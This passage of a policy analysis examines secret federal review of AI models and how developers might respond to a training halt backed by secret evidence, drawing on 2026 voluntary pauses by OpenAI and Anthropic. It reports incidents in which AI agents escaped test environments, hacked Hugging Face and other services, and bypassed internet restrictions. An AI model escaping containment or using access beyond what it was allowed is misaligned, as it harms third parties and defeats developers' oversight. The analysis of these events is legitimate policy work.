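Developers of open models are exempt from the review, but many are uneasy about it. Most were left out of the preview, according to Stan. Nolan reports that even companies working with open models don't know whether they could submit one. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, worries instead that the exemption will give Chinese open-model companies a "boost". Little evidence yet supports either prediction.

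The Center for American Progress is more concerned about abuse. It imagines a president secretly holding back one company's model while letting a rival release its own, or giving his party early access to a model before an election. The published order rules out neither of these hypothetical cases. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review any restriction on a model.

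The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that it is consulting "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. A White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the administration would not necessarily share material with everyone just because it was unclassified. This defence is odd because it suggests that the framework isn't classified and gives no reason to withhold it. A Semafor columnist suggests, more charitably, that officials have little to hide because they are still working out how to do this.

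There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hackers might find the test problems useful. But those reasons don't justify hiding which agencies conduct the review, how long it lasts or how a developer can dispute the result.

Congress may get to see more in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Senator Ed Markey joked about the number of subpoenas to come. A committee could demand the framework and the changes to the draft that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google requested. Those requests would be the most direct evidence of what the companies wanted from the framework.

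## How would AI developers respond to a training halt justified by secret evidence?

An American developer would probably obey a short halt, ask officials what would end it, and continue any research the order did not cover. A long halt, or one that left its rivals free to train, would give it much more reason to sue. No government is known to have ordered a developer to stop training a model, so these predictions rely on the closest analogies, which are restrictions on other kinds of business and voluntary pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

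### How a halt would differ from earlier restrictions

| Feature of the halt | Likely effect on the developer's response | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is domestic | More bargaining, less chance of leaving | Anthropic after the June letter |
| It covers one firm | An earlier lawsuit and complaints of unfair treatment | Bank Mellat |
| It covers every firm | Less resistance from each firm, more joint lobbying | European industry's letter on high-risk suppliers |
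| It is temporary | Compliance while talks continue | Anthropic after the June letter |
| It is permanent | Lawsuits, then substitutes or exit | Huawei and Kaspersky |
| It stops research, not sales | Less immediate loss, fewer outside allies | The voluntary pauses of 2026 |
| Outsiders can't see compliance | Narrow readings of the order | Huawei's source code in Britain |
| It relies on an international finding | Less to gain from moving; lawsuits against the government that enforces it | Fulmen |

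A domestic developer can't fall back on a home market in another country, as Kaspersky did. Its promises should be more credible than Kaspersky's, because no foreign government can order it to break them. But the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic even though the company is American.

A halt on one firm gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. If the halt covers every firm, none has that complaint, and each has less reason to sue because winning would free its rivals too. But officials would need broader grounds for a general halt. Evidence that spies had copied one company's unfinished model might justify stopping work at that company, but not at its competitors.

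Existing products would stay on sale during a training halt. TikTok's users and Fable 5's customers complained because they lost something they used, but people outside a company wouldn't miss a model that didn't exist yet. The developer would therefore start with fewer outside supporters, and its main loss would come months later, when a rival released something better. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, thought in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, developers would give up a release more readily than a training run, and Anthropic's quick obedience in June is a poor guide to how it would respond to a halt.

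Outsiders can't see what a data centre is computing. Huawei's British inspectors had a similar problem even with the company's cooperation, because they could not confirm that the code they read was the code in its equipment. A halted developer would be less likely than a seller to be caught cheating. Cheating would still be a large risk, since many employees would know about a big training run and some might report it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

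If an international body found a training run dangerous, a national government would still have to order the halt, and the developer would sue that government. Fulmen, the Iranian electrical company, won in the EU's top court because European governments would not show the judges the evidence behind their joint accusation. A training halt could be open to the same challenge if one country supplied the intelligence and forbade the others to use it in court. American judges defer more to the government on national security, so a developer couldn't count on the same result in the United States.

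### What developers stopped voluntarily in 2026

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research that let them run code or reach the internet. Its engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each stopped project to decide whether it could safely resume.

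In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It moved safety research into its new, more secure systems first. It said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring a model took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it.

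The second pause was broader. In September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, so the pause had no fixed end date.

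Anthropic temporarily paused some advanced training over the summer because of attacks by AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the company would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its security work by January.

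Postponing a run is easier than interrupting one, because the company can plan other uses for its staff and computers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security push and moved those engineers to security work.

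Research didn't stop. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, around the time of the two-week pause. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pause and the record may not have overlapped completely, and the count doesn't distinguish small tests from expensive runs. Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

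### What they said about their rivals

OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and asks for shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind. Sam Altman was firmer in September, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also thought companies should not wait for legislation before acting. In the same post, he said that by "pacing" AI he did not mean "stopping" it.

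*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that it has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

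These statements also serve the companies' interests, since both want rules that would bind their competitors. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. But Anthropic also put itself at a disadvantage by delaying a product when no law required it to. It announced the delay 11 days after listing its shares, when new investors were unlikely to welcome it.

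The pauses show that a developer can stop its most important training for weeks while continuing the rest of its work. They show less about how it would respond to a secret order, because OpenAI and Anthropic knew their reasons for pausing, chose what to stop and could decide when they had done enough. OpenAI could judge each project separately because it understood how its agents had escaped. Under a secret order, it would have to ask officials about each project or stop them all.

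Amodei would find it hard to oppose every halt on principle, because he wants regulators to be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases when the risks are unacceptable. But The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) notes that in June he wanted government power over AI strictly limited to four kinds of risk, with protection against arbitrary decisions. If the government withheld its reasons for a halt, Anthropic could not check whether either condition had been met. The company would probably accept the government's authority but object to the secrecy, much as it did in June.

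### How much time a lawsuit could save

Suppose a developer obeys a halt that would last T weeks and sues on the first day, with a probability p of winning an injunction after t weeks. An injunction would shorten the halt by T − t weeks, and a failed lawsuit would save no time, so suing saves about p × (T − t) weeks on average.

With t = 2.5 and an assumed p of 0.3, a 6-week halt gives 0.3 × (6 − 2.5), or about 1 week. A 52-week halt gives 0.3 × (52 − 2.5), or about 15 weeks.

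Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon give two very different values for t. The company won its California injunction 17 days (about 2.5 weeks) after filing. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to issue its main ruling, which went against Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The table shows what each value would mean for a developer with the same 30 per cent chance of winning.

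| Time until a judge lifts the halt | Average saving, 6-week halt | Average saving, 52-week halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks | About 1 week | About 15 weeks |
| 200 days | None | About 7 weeks |

Without an early injunction, a lawsuit can't shorten a halt that lasts less than about 29 weeks. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, the department ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. If that order came soon after the designation of 3 March, the deadline passed before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

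The formula also fits Anthropic's decision not to sue over the June letter, which made the models unavailable for 18 days. An injunction as fast as the one in March would have brought them back one day earlier. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected gain from suing was about seven hours. Anthropic couldn't have known exactly how long the interruption would last, but it expected a short one.

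Suing might also make officials less willing to negotiate. If a failed lawsuit adds d weeks to the halt, suing is worthwhile only when the expected weeks saved by winning, p × (T − t), exceed the expected weeks added by losing, (1 − p) × d. Under the same assumptions, suing is not worthwhile if d is more than 1.5 weeks for a 6-week halt, or more than about 21 weeks for a 52-week halt. The risk of annoying officials is therefore worth taking only when the halt is long. This calculation may overstate the danger, because the Commerce Department settled with Anthropic in June while the company was suing the Pentagon.

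The formula omits the possibility that a higher court might suspend the injunction, or that officials might replace the order with a better one, as the Pentagon did with Hesai. It also omits a benefit of suing, since a lawsuit can force the government to disclose its reasons. A developer that learned them could start fixing the problem, which might save more time than the injunction, though the benefit would be small if all the important evidence were classified.

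### How narrowly a developer could read the order

Developers improve models in many ways, so they could dispute which work an order to stop "training" covers. Engineers could stop pre-training a new model but continue reinforcement learning on an old one. They could test ideas on small models, prepare data or make their software more efficient, and then apply the results when the halt ended. A six-week halt on the largest run would therefore delay the next model by less than six weeks.

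OpenAI said its September pause covered tool use "defined broadly", but a company worried about its competitors would read a government's order more narrowly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the developers, accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy a California law, SB 53, and relying on another in practice. The separate documents could have an innocent explanation, since a law's requirements may differ from those of a company's own policy. Still, a developer that treats legal duties as a minimum would probably treat a halt the same way.

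The order's wording would influence which loopholes developers looked for. Amodei has described two kinds of law, one limiting the computing power that companies use to expand AI capabilities and the other banning models that exceed a certain capability and lack proper safeguards. He prefers the second. A limit on computing power would reward engineers for getting more out of each chip, while a limit on capability would lead to arguments about measurement. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate it differently.

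Secrecy makes it harder to tell a reasonable narrow reading of a halt order from evasion. If officials feared that spies would steal an unfinished model, a small training run on a secure system might be harmless. If they feared something in the training data, a small run on the same data could be what they wanted to prevent. A developer that didn't know which danger officials feared could continue in good faith and still defeat the order's purpose.

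Anthropic went further than the June letter required because it couldn't quickly check its users' nationality. But it can easily tell a small training run from a large one, so its June response doesn't show that it would interpret a halt broadly. Criminal penalties would make any developer more careful. The developer's lawyers would probably ask the government to approve specific projects in writing, and officials would then have to reveal a little about what worried them.

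Outside evaluators could check whether developers comply with a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not fully provided it because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who could see only part of a company's research might miss a training run in another part.

### What different halts would lead to

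If a halt seemed likely to end within about six weeks, a developer would stop the named runs quickly, object in public and negotiate. It would ask for its cleared staff to see the evidence. That request would be realistic for a company like Anthropic, which had a top-secret clearance before its dispute with the Pentagon. The developer might also offer a safety case, a written argument that a run is safe enough to proceed, though this would help only if the developer could guess what officials feared. OpenAI now prepares a safety case before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

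The evidence is strongest for short halts, because a real order and several voluntary pauses all suggest that developers would comply. If a developer sued in the first week of a halt it expected to last less than a month, that would be evidence against this prediction.

A year-long halt would be much harder to accept than a six-week one. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He says American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A year-long halt on American training could therefore eliminate that lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace and the Americans made no progress. Some research would continue, so the assumption of no progress is unrealistic, but the risk to the lead explains why a company might cooperate for six weeks and resist for a year. The company would probably sue within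 weeks and lobby Congress while still obeying the main ban. It would still be unlikely to move abroad, because it couldn't easily take its data centres or chip supply with it.

For a halt between these lengths, the developer's response would depend on whether officials named a condition it could meet. Amodei has proposed a law that would bar companies from using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and would let an agency extend that period. The proposal limits the use of a finished model and doesn't ban training, but it suggests that Anthropic could tolerate a halt of about three months under clear rules that applied to everyone.

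If officials halted only one developer, it would probably sue sooner than over a general halt of the same length. Customers and researchers might start leaving for rivals before the halt ended, and the firm could argue, as Bank Mellat did, that the government had no good reason to single it out. Its competitors would probably take advantage of the halt, judging by OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon. The halted firm might also ask the government to impose the same rule on everyone, which would remove its disadvantage without it having to disprove the secret evidence.

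A halt that covered both American and Chinese developers would remove the developers' main public objection to stopping. Altman thinks international coordination is the clearest case where OpenAI would need the government's help. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has also asked for international standards to solve "collective action problems", in which each company would slow down if the others did but not alone. Developers would probably accept a short international halt if inspectors could verify that everyone was obeying it, but they might still oppose an indefinite one. Mowshowitz has called on Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects he would not.

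An international halt is the hardest kind to justify with secret evidence. A government would have to persuade foreign rivals without revealing how it obtained the information, and those rivals would suspect a trick. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's call for slower development as an attempt to hold China back. A test that scientists in rival countries could repeat would be much more useful than a classified report, but then the main evidence would no longer be secret.

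### Whether higher stakes would change the response

Most of the cases behind these predictions involved ordinary commercial losses and uncertain threats. If officials believed that a training run could kill large numbers of people, judges, rivals and the government might behave differently.

Judges would probably be even more reluctant to interfere. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of Anthropic's designations partly because the country was at war, and a credible warning of catastrophe might have a stronger effect. If the chance of an injunction fell from 0.3 to 0.1, suing would shorten a year-long halt by about 5 weeks on average instead of 15. Suing would then be a mistake if losing added more than about five and a half weeks to the halt. The developer would also have more money at stake, so it might sue anyway. Higher stakes therefore make it less certain that a developer would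 sue over a long halt, but it would still probably comply with a short one.

Rivals are harder to predict. They might stop their own work if they believed the warning. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. But rivals might also doubt the warning and see a chance to overtake a competitor. If the evidence stayed secret, they would have to judge the danger from the government's behaviour, and a halt on one firm would look less like a response to a general danger than a halt on all of them.

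Governments could go much further than they have so far. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before when they cared enough. It expresses more hope for domestic rules than international ones, though it is still fairly pessimistic about both. A determined government could put inspectors in data centres or cut off a developer's access to chips, which would make it much riskier for developers to interpret the order narrowly.

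Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, although his administration had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. Amodei's proposal would extend such a power to training. If Congress clearly authorised halts, a developer could no longer argue that officials had exceeded their powers simply by ordering one. It would have to show that they had misapplied the law or violated the Constitution, and it would probably have less chance of winning an early injunction.
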